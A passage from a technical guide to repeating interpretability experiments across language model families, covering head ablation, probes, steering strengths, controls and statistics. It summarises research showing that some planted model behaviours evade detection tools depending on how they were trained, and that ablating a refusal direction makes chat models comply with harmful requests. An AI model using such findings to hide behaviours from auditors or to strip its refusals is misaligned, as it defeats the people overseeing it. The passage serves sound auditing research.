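where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query or key vector and $r$ is the number of query heads in a group. Sharing saves memory, because a model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes the design as almost universal in modern open models. A researcher who moves from GPT-2 or Pythia to a current family will therefore nearly always change the attention design too.

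#### What counts as one head

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so six query heads share each key-value head, compared with seven in the other two Qwen models. Venkatesh ablates a Qwen head by removing its shared key-value head, which disables the whole group of query heads that use it. In each Qwen model, the five most important heads for the indirect-object task all belong to one group, as one would expect if ablating any of them disables them all.

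Counting query heads instead changes the comparison between the two models of similar size:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B, heads disabled | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablations | Qwen2.5-1.5B, query heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 of 384 | 1 | 6 of 336 |
| Induction | 22 of 384 | 6 | 12 to 36 of 336 |
| Facts | 50 of 384 | 1 | 6 of 336 |

For induction, the number depends on how many of the six ablations fell in the same group. There must be at least two groups, because the sixth ablation still added damage. By this count, Qwen is no longer more concentrated on the indirect-object task, and the induction result could go either way. Only the gap on facts clearly survives. (These figures may overstate what Qwen needs, since disabling one or two query heads in a group might be enough. Nobody can tell without ablating them separately.)

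#### Facts and the first layer

Venkatesh tested Pythia's factual recall with sentences to complete, such as "The capital of France is", and Qwen's with a question-and-answer format. The facts also differed, because Venkatesh selected the shared facts within each family, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen. This selection affects the comparison between families. On all the facts that each model could recall, the count was only four for Pythia-6.9B and one for Qwen2.5-7B, the two largest models. That gap is far smaller than the change with size within Pythia.

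The location of the important Qwen heads is a further problem. In Venkatesh's tables, each of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models has a single key-value head that is the most important one for both indirect objects and facts, and it is in layer 0, the first layer. All later layers build on that layer's output, so removing part of it may damage the model's processing of any text. This is more plausible because two such different tasks depend on the same head, which may well do something general.

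Venkatesh checked that ablating heads in other layers did no harm, which shows that the damage depends on the layer but not that it is specific to the task. Testing that would require measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text after the same ablation. The induction result avoids this problem, since the strongest induction heads in the two larger Qwen models are in the middle of the network.

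The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its table gives one ablation for factual recall, but the text gives eight in one place and one in another. Venkatesh describes a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck. A count of eight would support this, but if the correct count is one, the count doesn't change between the two sizes, and the evidence for a transition is that the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0.

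#### What would settle it

Venkatesh considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation for the difference between the two families, but acknowledges that they also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would take matched models trained with and without it. His results show that the families differ on this measure but not why, and part of the difference comes from the unit of counting.

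*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that family matters more than size. It compares 17 models on a score for how observable their internal states are. Within Qwen2.5, the score stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 over a 64-fold range of sizes, with no clear trend, while the differences between families were much larger. But the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The p-value for the family effect is 0.061 without Gemma and 0.125 without GPT-2, both above the usual limit of 0.05, although the paper calls the effect significant whichever family is left out. The differences between families also may not be due to architecture.

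A controlled test seems feasible. *GQA* (2023), the paper that introduced grouped-query attention, describes how to convert an existing model by averaging the key and value matrices of several heads and then continuing the original training for a small fraction of its length. One could convert Pythia-1.4B this way and give an unconverted copy the same extra training, so that both copies share their data, tokenizer and prompts. If the converted copy needed fewer query heads for the same task, attention design would be the likely cause. But the conversion starts from heads that formed without sharing keys and values, so a model trained with grouped-query attention from the beginning could still turn out differently.

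### When only the training differs

Post-training also differs between families, and it can change what interpretability tools find even when the behaviour is the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour. The three behaviours, all harmless, were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. The 61 model organisms came from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and a chat version of Gemma 3.

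Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train each behaviour into a model. One added the behaviour during a stage of the model's original post-training. The others trained a finished model on example conversations, on documents that describe the behaviour, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. They adjusted the training so that the models in each comparison showed the behaviour about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points. Otherwise a tool might do better on one model because the behaviour was stronger there.

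The results still depended heavily on the training method. One of the four tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained by the seven methods. The researchers also trained "students" on these models' outputs, always giving the student a different base model from its teacher's. Each student showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher, but the oracle identified it in students only 16.3 per cent of the time. That rate was 28.9 per cent for students whose teachers were trained on example conversations and 5.6 per cent for those whose teachers were trained on pairs of answers.

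In some cases, the base model also affected which training methods gave the most readable models. The rankings of the methods were similar in OLMo and Gemma for the preference for Italian food, but differed substantially for the false facts about cakes. The order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake facts, which the tools detected poorly.

If a behaviour is easier to find in one developer's chat model than in another's, a researcher can't assume that architecture or scale is the reason, because training the same base model in two different ways can make as large a difference. One way to control for this is to train the behaviour into both families with the same method, then repeat the comparison with a second method. The evidence that training method matters this much comes from small models with planted behaviours, so it is less clear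 how much post-training affects something that models learn in ordinary training, such as a truth direction.

### A smaller model as the second family

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) started with a large model and then moved to a small one. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to simulate people in economic games and creative tasks, and steered it with probe directions and sparse autoencoder features. In one game, the model chose between a guaranteed payment of 50 and a 50 per cent chance of a different amount. Steering along the probe direction changed how large that amount had to be before the model took the gamble.

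To check whether their probe results were specific to Llama's architecture, researchers repeated the procedure on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which has a tenth as many parameters as the Llama model. Steering again moved the switching point over a wide range, and stronger steering moved it further. Probes for creativity classified about 85 per cent of held-out answers correctly in Qwen, compared with about 92 per cent in Llama. The best layer was 17 of 28 in Qwen and 48 of 80 in Llama, about 60 per cent of the depth in both.

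This is good evidence that the procedure doesn't need a 70-billion-parameter model or the Llama family. Size and family changed together, so we can't attribute the 7-point drop in accuracy to either one. If steering had failed in Qwen, the cause would have been just as unclear, because a weaker model may play the game badly. Fan and colleagues say the check tests whether the probe method works on another model and is not a full comparison of models. They didn't repeat the autoencoder experiments in Qwen, so those findings still come only from Llama.

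A check in a second family also can't remove a flaw that both experiments share. In the gambling game, the probe's training labels were the model's own choices. Models gamble more often when the possible reward is larger, so a probe could predict the choice just from the reward size given in the prompt. That would work equally well in Llama and Qwen. Comparing trials with the same reward would show whether the probe detects anything more.

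*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports how strongly simulation results depend on design details, first in GPT-5.2 and then in three advanced models from other developers. It uses only advanced models so that sensitivity can't be attributed to weak ability. The paper tests only behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to interpretability. The second model should be about as capable as the first when the question is whether two families have the same mechanism. A smaller model is suitable for testing whether a method still works with less capable models.

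### What to match

No researcher can give two families the same training data after the fact, but the following are under the researcher's control.

1. Task ability. Both models should do the task well, preferably about equally well. One way is to use only the prompts that both answer correctly. This can change the mix of prompts, which matters because, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found, a model may handle different prompts for one task by different mechanisms. The mix of prompt types should therefore be the same in both models, and it helps to report the results on all prompts as well.

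2. Prompt meaning. The same words can set different tasks. A base model, which has had no post-training, will usually complete "The capital of France is" with a name, while a chat model may treat it as a message to discuss. If the two models need different formats, the researcher should run both formats in at least one of them. Testing Pythia on Venkatesh's question format, for example, would have shown how much of the gap on facts came from the format.

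3. Token position. Positions should correspond by their role in the sentence, such as "the last token of the city's name", because token numbers don't line up between tokenizers. A full stop may also merge with the character after it. In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is often part of a marker, so "the last token" and "the end of the statement" are different places.

4. Relative depth. Layer 14 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to layer 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 11 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. The search over the other layers should then be equally thorough in both models.

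5. Base or chat version. A base model should be compared with a base model, and a chat model with a chat model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats this as an experiment of its own, with the base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Such a pair shows how much post-training changes the result within one family, which helps in judging a difference between two chat models from different developers.

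The measurement also has to be the same. In grouped-query models, *Focusing on Language* (2025) scales the output of each query head separately, so researchers can ablate single query heads in both families. Changing a shared key or value is a broader intervention, since a change to a shared key alters the attention of every query head in the group (*MetaSteer*, 2026). Numerical precision matters less, but large models often run at lower precision to save memory. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, running Qwen3-32B at 8 bits instead of 16 changed the steering effect from 4.9 to 4.3, which is within the margin of error.

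For circuits, the search method also has to match. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and compared the top 15 components from each with 15 heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Edge attribution patching found nine of the 15. A method that splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts found none, yet its circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. If a researcher had used one method in GPT-2 and the other in Qwen, a complete lack of overlap would not have been evidence that the two families differ.

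The rule for comparing circuits also needs care, because it can change how much two circuits appear to overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from two versions of a small transformer that predicts steps in proofs, one with all its weights and one with three quarters of them set to zero. The two circuits shared many attention heads when a fixed rule picked the top ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to chance. A researcher should therefore choose the rule before looking at the second family, and calculate how much two random circuits of the same sizes would overlap.

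## Repeating the probe and the causal test in the second model

Once the prompts, token positions and model versions are matched, the researcher can run the probe on N first, because it takes little computing and shows which layers to look at. The causal test comes second and depends much more on settings that have to be found again in N, above all the steering strength.

### Fitting the probe again

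The researcher trains a new probe on N's activations, using the same procedure, statements and labels as in M.

Some settings need rescaling even then. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a 9-billion Qwen and a 12-billion Gemma. Their probes have the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

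where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two class means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ limits how far the probe adapts to that covariance. The average variance per dimension, $\tau$, was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. With $\lambda = 1$, the probe would almost ignore the covariance in Llama and follow it almost without limit in Gemma, so the same number would give two different methods. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by setting $\lambda$ as a multiple of each model's own $\tau$. For a logistic-regression probe, it helps to rescale every dimension to the same variance before training.

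As before, fitting the probe, choosing the layer and computing the final score each need a separate set of statements. Statements that share a question belong in the same set, because a probe trained on some of a question's answers would have an unfair advantage on the rest. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *The Confidence Manifold* with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people and models are prone to answer with common misconceptions. Each question comes with right and wrong answers.

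In the eleven models that Cho and colleagues tested, the best layer ranged from 46 per cent of the depth in Llama-3.2-3B to the last layer in three sizes of GPT-2. Choosing a slightly wrong layer may not matter much for the probe, though. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at 44 per cent of the depth in advance, and the probe's AUROC there, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of its AUROC at the best layer in every model they tested.

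The score also needs an interval. For an AUROC of $A$ on $n_+$ true and $n_-$ false statements, a standard approximation of the squared standard error is

$$\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_--1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_+\,n_-}.$$

If N scores 0.92 on 200 true and 200 false statements, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.95. That range includes the pass mark of 0.90, so the result is undecided, and settling it would take about 400 statements of each kind. If several statements share a question, bootstrapping whole questions is better. The researcher also repeats the control-label test in N, because a wider model gives the probe more capacity to memorise.

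### What the text and the output already reveal

A probe score of 0.92 in both models means little if a classifier given only the words scores 0.90. This text baseline is the same for M and N, so it is also the simplest explanation for their agreement. Cho and colleagues tested a crude version of it, a probe given only the length of the answer, which scored 0.54.

The second baseline uses the model's output. One such measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. Cho and colleagues compared it with a simple internal measure, the distance from an activation to the average activation for right answers and to the average for wrong answers. These are the AUROCs of both measures for Qwen2-7B on four sets of questions.

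| Measure | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Distance to class averages | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The internal measure is far better on TruthfulQA, where the model confidently gives wrong answers, and about equal elsewhere. (Another table in the paper lists 0.64 for P(True) on TruthfulQA, which still leaves a large gap.) A researcher who changed the model and the dataset at the same time could easily mistake this difference between datasets for a difference between models.

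Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that a model's output often predicts its wrong answers better than a probe does. They gave seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was wrong, which they call a hallucination. The output baseline was the model's confidence, measured as the length-adjusted probability of its answer.

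| Model | Questions right | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence beat the probe in the five largest models, even though each probe score is the best of five token positions. The probe can flag a question before the model starts answering, which is a practical advantage.

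Roy and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that models below 400 million parameters have no measurable signal. GPT-2 Small's probe scored slightly higher than those of the two largest models. With 66 right answers and 434 wrong ones, its margin of error is about ±0.08, so its score is clearly above chance. Only the result for Pythia-160M is compatible with guessing.

These scores are much lower than the 0.80 to 0.97 that Cho and colleagues report for their eleven models on TruthfulQA. The models, questions and task all differ. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made answers and probed the activations at the end. When they applied their measure to answers that Qwen2-7B had chosen itself, the measure's AUROC on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.957 to 0.688. A replication therefore has to specify whether it uses supplied answers or the model's own.

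### Why a repeated probe is the weaker evidence

A successful probe in N shows only that the information is present in N, and two models trained on similar web text will contain much of the same information. Both were trained on text saying that Paris is in France, for example, and both need something like that fact to predict the next word. Probes could therefore succeed in both models even if the models answer questions by different mechanisms.

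Passing the probe test may be only weak evidence that N relies on a truth direction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 95 per cent of models that rely on one would pass, along with 80 per cent of models that don't. If the researcher starts out thinking N is as likely as not to rely on one, a pass raises the probability from 50 to 54 per cent. Now suppose 70 per cent of the models that rely on one would pass a steering test with good controls, and only 5 per cent of the others. A pass on that test alone would raise the probability from 50 to 93 per cent. All eleven models that Cho and colleagues tested had a good correctness probe, so passing the probe test does little to distinguish one model from another.

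The probe may also point in a direction that isn't much use for steering. Imagine activations with two dimensions,

$$x_1 = t + e, \qquad x_2 = e,$$

where $t$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and $e$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second dimension contains no information about truth. But a probe can subtract it from the first to cancel the noise, and $x_1 - x_2$ separates the classes perfectly, while $x_1$ alone has an AUROC of only 0.76. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$ and the best probe is $(1, -1)$. If the researcher steers along the probe, only 71 per cent of the push's length lies along the direction in which the classes differ, and the rest changes something unrelated.

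Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of separation in real models. For truthfulness and sentiment, they tested a range of directions between a covariance-adjusted probe and the plain difference in means. In all three models, the direction that steered each concept best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that detected it best. This order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

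The difference in means is therefore the better default for the causal test in N. Because the claims about N concern one direction, the researcher should also report how well the difference in means does as a probe, alongside the best probe's score. Cho and colleagues report AUROCs in Qwen2-7B of 0.84 for the difference in means and 0.92 for the best probe.

### Why steering strengths don't carry over

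The researcher now has a native direction, one found in N itself. It is worth checking, before steering with this direction, how clearly the two classes separate along it and how well the differences between individual pairs of statements agree with their average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that both measures help predict whether steering works, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that separation correlates consistently with steerability across model families. If both measures are much lower in N than in M, weak steering in N would not be surprising.

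The next setting is the steering strength. A steering vector of length 10 can be a large change in one model and a negligible one in another, because the size of activations differs so much between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the average length of activations at the layers where it steered three models.

| Model | Average activation length | Steering strength | Strength as a share of the length |
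|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,577 | up to 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | 772 | up to 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama | 35 | up to 10 | 0.29 |

Llama's strength of 10 would be 0.6 per cent of an activation's length in Qwen, probably too little to notice. Qwen's strength of 1,000 would be 29 times an activation's length in Llama and would overwhelm everything else the model had computed. A researcher who used either model's strength in the other would find no useful effect and might conclude that the second model lacks the concept.

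*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The size of the models' activations seems a likelier reason for this gap than the paper's main explanation, which is that the two sets of autoencoder vectors are scaled differently. The paper's formula divides each vector by its own length before multiplying by the strength, which removes that difference in scale.

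The usual solution is to set the strength as a share $c$ of the activation's own length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this separately for each token, so that $c$ has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. The choice of token matters if the researcher uses an average length instead. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Qwen's average was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the text that the model generated. A push of 1,000 was therefore 63 per cent of the length on the prompt and 119 per cent on the answer.

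*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues for measuring a push against the length of the difference in means instead. In its model, the activations had lengths of about 244 to 391 and the differences in means had lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as a whole activation would have been about seven times as large as any contrast in the data and would have produced degenerate text. This is a good argument against $c = 1$, but a push of $c = 0.14$ would have been about as long as the contrast. The conversion between the two units varies between models, however. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the difference in means was between 12 and 27 per cent of the activation's length across sizes of Qwen3, so a push of $c = 0.2$ would be 1.7 times as long as the difference in means in one model and 0.7 times as long in another. Reporting the push in both units for M and N takes one extra line.

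#### Sweeping the strength and the layer

Choosing a good unit doesn't determine the right strength. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the effect rose with $c$, peaked at a low to intermediate value and then fell as steering disrupted the model's predictions. Two models could therefore have the same peak effect but look very different at one fixed $c$, so the researcher has to sweep the strength in both. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sweeps from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Finer steps at the low end make sense where the natural contrast is only 0.12 to 0.27.

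The sweep should cover layers too, again with separate prompts or concepts for the final test. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows what happens otherwise. At a fixed layer two thirds of the way through the network, with $c = 1$, the share of concepts that passed the steering test in five sizes of Qwen3 was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. After a search on held-out concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75, and every model did best at about 80 per cent of the depth. (The second set of figures also uses more concepts, so the pairs aren't exactly comparable.)

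Using raw units, a fixed setting and a cruder measure of success together had produced an even more misleading result, a steering effect that grew steadily with model size. Correcting any one of the three made the trend non-significant. With all three corrected, the slope was +0.31 per doubling of size (interval −0.11 to +0.73), so a moderate trend is still possible.

### Fixing the side effects

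A strong enough push in almost any direction will change a model's answers, if only by damaging the model. A direction can also look better than another simply because the researcher pushed harder. Sadeghi and Becker control for this by measuring how much each intervention changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N_0|}\sum_{x\in N_0}\sum_{v} p_0(v\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v\mid x)}{p_c(v\mid x)}.$$

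Here $N_0$ is the set of neutral sentences, $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, and $p_0$ and $p_c$ are the model's probabilities without and with steering. $K$ is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. If steering lowers the probability of one token from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises all the others in proportion, the sum over tokens for that sentence is about 0.02.

The researcher picks a limit for $K$ before the experiment, increases the strength of each direction until $K$ reaches that limit, and compares the effects there. For small pushes, $K$ grows with the square of the strength, while the steering effect usually grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Suppose direction A has an effect of 0.40 with $K = 0.08$, and direction B has an effect of 0.25 with $K = 0.02$ (invented numbers). A has the larger effect, but with a limit of 0.02 its strength has to be halved, which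 reduces its effect to about 0.20, below B's.

Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit for each model and concept, which is enough for comparing directions within a model. To compare the size of the effect in M and N, it seems better to use one limit for both, and to report the result at a second limit in case the order of the two models changes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) similarly takes the largest behavioural gain among the strengths that remain feasible. None of these limits guarantees that steering did no harm on the task itself. Sadeghi and Becker point out that equal disruption of neutral text needn't mean equal disruption of answers to questions, so the researcher should also read some of the steered answers.

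### Control directions of equal size

The control directions go through the same steps, at the same layer and on the same tokens. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) draws random vectors and scales them to the length of the real intervention. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the real direction, so almost none of its effect can come from the concept.

One random direction isn't enough as a control. If the real direction were no better than random, it would still have the largest effect by chance in one experiment out of $k+1$, where $k$ is the number of controls. That is 17 per cent with five controls, 5 per cent with 20 and 2 per cent with 50. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used five controls at most strengths and 50 at the most important one.

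The researcher can match a random push to the real one by length or by side effects. If a random push of equal length barely changes neutral text, the researcher can also increase it until it reaches the same limit for $K$. A real direction that beats the controls in both comparisons is much more convincing. Random vectors are a fairly weak control, because a model may be insensitive to most directions in its residual stream. The difference in means for an unrelated concept, such as the language of a text, is a stronger control. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* adds a reverse test. If adding the Paris direction makes Paris more likely than Tokyo, then adding the Tokyo direction should make Tokyo more likely than Paris.

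Ablation has no strength to choose, but it does need a reference point. *Steering the Language Axis* subtracts only the part of the activation that differs from the average along the direction:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^{T}\hat v\big)\,\hat v,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. If N's activations all have a large constant component along $\hat v$, setting the whole component to zero would shift every activation far from its normal range and could harm N for reasons unrelated to truth. Random directions are poor controls here, because an activation usually has almost nothing along them to remove. Ablating the direction for an unrelated concept is a fairer test.

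The causal test has to measure the behaviour of N itself. Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction in five models, and the AUROC of their probes fell to about 0.50. This shows that the direction is necessary for detection, as they say, but not that the models need it to answer questions. Their estimate that the causal effect occupies at most five dimensions has the same limitation, because they swapped parts of stored activations and checked a classifier's prediction without running the language model on the altered activations. Of their three interventions, only steering is a causal test of the model's behaviour.

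### How often steering works in other models

The largest of these replications had discouraging results. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier papers had tested these methods on a handful of models.

Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. A model that sees "hot, cold; big, small; fast," can infer from the examples that it should give the opposite. To make a function vector, the researcher takes the attention heads that matter most for such a task, averages each head's output over many prompts with examples, and adds the sum of these averages to the residual stream on a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, which replaces the activation at the same layer on a prompt without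 them. If the vector contains the task, the model should do as well as it does with examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks, such as opposites, capital cities and translation. The table gives the share of model-task pairs that reached a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
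| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The gap between the top two rows shows how much a fair test depends on the settings. With the original strength and few heads, function vectors came close to normal accuracy in a fifth of the cases. After a search over strengths from 0.5 to 64 times the original and up to 1,024 heads, they did so in about half. Many of the apparent failures in new models therefore came from the settings. For example, function vectors for capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had no effect until they included 128 heads, whereas about ten were enough for another model in the original work.

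The search may also make the method look better than it is, because each task had only 50 test items and Da Silva and colleagues took the best score among a very large number of combinations. This makes the remaining failures harder to dismiss. Even after the search, about a quarter of the combinations didn't reach half the accuracy that the models had with examples. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in the models' architecture that explained the failures, including the number of layers, heads and key-value heads. However, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

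The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It is steering only in a loose sense, because it changes how the model's output is calculated and adds no direction. The original paper tested it on the first generation of Llama models, and Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models. On the strictest TruthfulQA measure, which requires the model to rank the one correct answer highest, DoLa helped in two models (the original Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B), made no difference in five and did harm in three. Even in the original Llama model, part of the benefit came from a calculation mistake that a check in that model would have caught. DoLa had appeared to raise the score on a second measure from 0.41 to 0.64, but with correct probabilities the score reached only 0.52.

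#### Zero corrections in 42 settings

Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by steering along the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. They tested seven models at six strengths each, three in each direction. They report that steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 settings. Qwen2.5-7B had about 180 wrong answers, so zero successes would rule out a true success rate above about 2 per cent.

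This is strong evidence against one intervention, a push at one layer on the last token of the prompt. Roy and colleagues say that other interventions might work. They also seem to have expected a lot from the direction, since a model that never learned who won a certain race can't produce the name just because its activations move towards "right". Sadeghi and Becker's results support this reading. They steered three models towards "unknown", and the models declined to answer 18 to 44 per cent more of the questions on which they had been wrong and inconsistent. For wrong answers that the models had repeated consistently, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering therefore had a clear causal effect on how often the models declined to answer, but it rarely produced the correct answer, even where the model had sometimes given it before.

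The exact zero is also a little suspicious. Roy and colleagues repeated the test with randomly sampled answers, so a few wrong answers should have become right by chance. They don't report results for a random direction or for an intervention that is known to work, so we can't tell whether the steering changed the answers at all. A good positive control would be to patch in activations from a prompt that states the answer. If that also corrected nothing, the problem would be in the code or the scoring. This control is particularly useful in a second model family, where the layers often have different names in the software and a mistake can leave the model unchanged without any error message.

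#### Effects that did recur

Cho and colleagues had more success. They steered Qwen2-7B along its correctness direction, at every token, while it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The share of wrong answers was 61 per cent with the strongest push away from correct answers and 52 per cent with the strongest push towards them, a difference of 9.1 points before rounding. With a random direction, the difference was −0.8 points. In five more models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the difference along the correctness direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. Qwen2-7B's share of wrong answers without steering was 56 per cent, so steering towards correct answers reduced it by only about 4 points.

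In the best-known result of this kind, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction controls refusal in many open chat models from several developers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made them comply with harmful ones. The direction was a difference in means, as Sadeghi and Becker note, and each model had its own. Success with both adding and ablating in so many models is much stronger evidence than a set of matching probes. Later work found that other directions can also change whether a model refuses, so the safest reading of the original result is that one direction is enough to control refusal in these models under the test conditions. The result also doesn't show that other concepts are as easy to steer.

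### A results table for two models

Cho and colleagues report figures detailed enough to fill in a table for the chat versions of a first model, Qwen2-7B, and a second from another family, Gemma-2-2B. The steering effects are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean fewer wrong answers.

| Measurement | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for the probe | 20 of 28 | 15 of 26 |
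| AUROC of the best probe | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.01 |
| AUROC of the difference in means | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Wrong answers without steering | 56% | 57% |
| Effect of the correctness direction | +9.1 | +2.8 |
| Effect of a random direction | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| Effect of an orthogonal direction | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| Correctness direction minus orthogonal | +9.4 | +7.3 |
| Side effect on unrelated text | not measured | not measured |

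The best layers in the two models are at 71 and 58 per cent of the depth. If the researcher had predicted that Gemma's best layer would be within 10 percentage points of the other model's, the prediction would have failed narrowly, but this would be little evidence about whether the direction has the same function in both models.

The best probes in the two models score almost equally well. The ± figures show the spread across five parts of the data, not 95 per cent intervals. The difference-in-means direction scores about ten points lower in both models, as expected, because it ignores the noise. On the probe scores alone, the finding would appear to hold in both families.

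Without steering, the two models give wrong answers about equally often, so neither has more room to improve. This makes the comparison fairer than their difference in size might suggest.

For the correctness direction, treating the two ends of the sweep as separate samples of 617 questions gives each model's effect a margin of about ±5.5 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because both ends use the same questions. Qwen's effect is clearly above zero, but Gemma's could be zero. The difference between the two models is 6.3 points with a margin of almost ±8, so the table doesn't establish that Gemma is harder to steer either.

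Both control directions had effects close to zero in Qwen. In Gemma, both had larger effects than the correctness direction, but with the opposite sign. A push of this size evidently changes Gemma's answers whatever its direction, so the correctness direction's effect of +2.8 is not distinctive. The two controls are also nearly the same vector, because the orthogonal direction is the random one with its component along the correctness direction removed, and that component is small in thousands of dimensions. Each model therefore has roughly one control, when it should have at least 20.

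Cho and colleagues define specificity as the effect of steering along the correctness direction minus the effect of steering along an orthogonal control direction, and they stress that it is above 4 points in all six models. For Gemma, however, only 2.8 of the 7.3 points come from the correctness direction. The rest come from the control, which made answers worse. The margin of error on the difference is also nearly ±8 points. If a single control had happened to improve answers by a similar amount instead, specificity would have been negative with the same steering effect.

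Cho and colleagues scaled the steering to each model's own activations, up to a quarter of their average length at each end of the sweep, so the strengths are comparable. Without a measurement on unrelated text, it is still unclear how much the steering disturbed each model as a side effect. The scoring doesn't measure this, because it counts the words an answer shares with lists of right and wrong answers.

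The table supports the claims that a probe can predict from either model's activations whether an answer is correct, and that steering along the correctness direction changes how often Qwen2-7B is wrong. It doesn't settle whether steering has this effect in Gemma-2-2B. The next experiment would run 20 or more control directions in Gemma, sweep the layer and strength on separate questions, and use enough new questions to reduce the margin of error to about 2 points. That would take about 4,700 questions, more than five times as many as TruthfulQA contains.

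## Carrying a direction from one model into another

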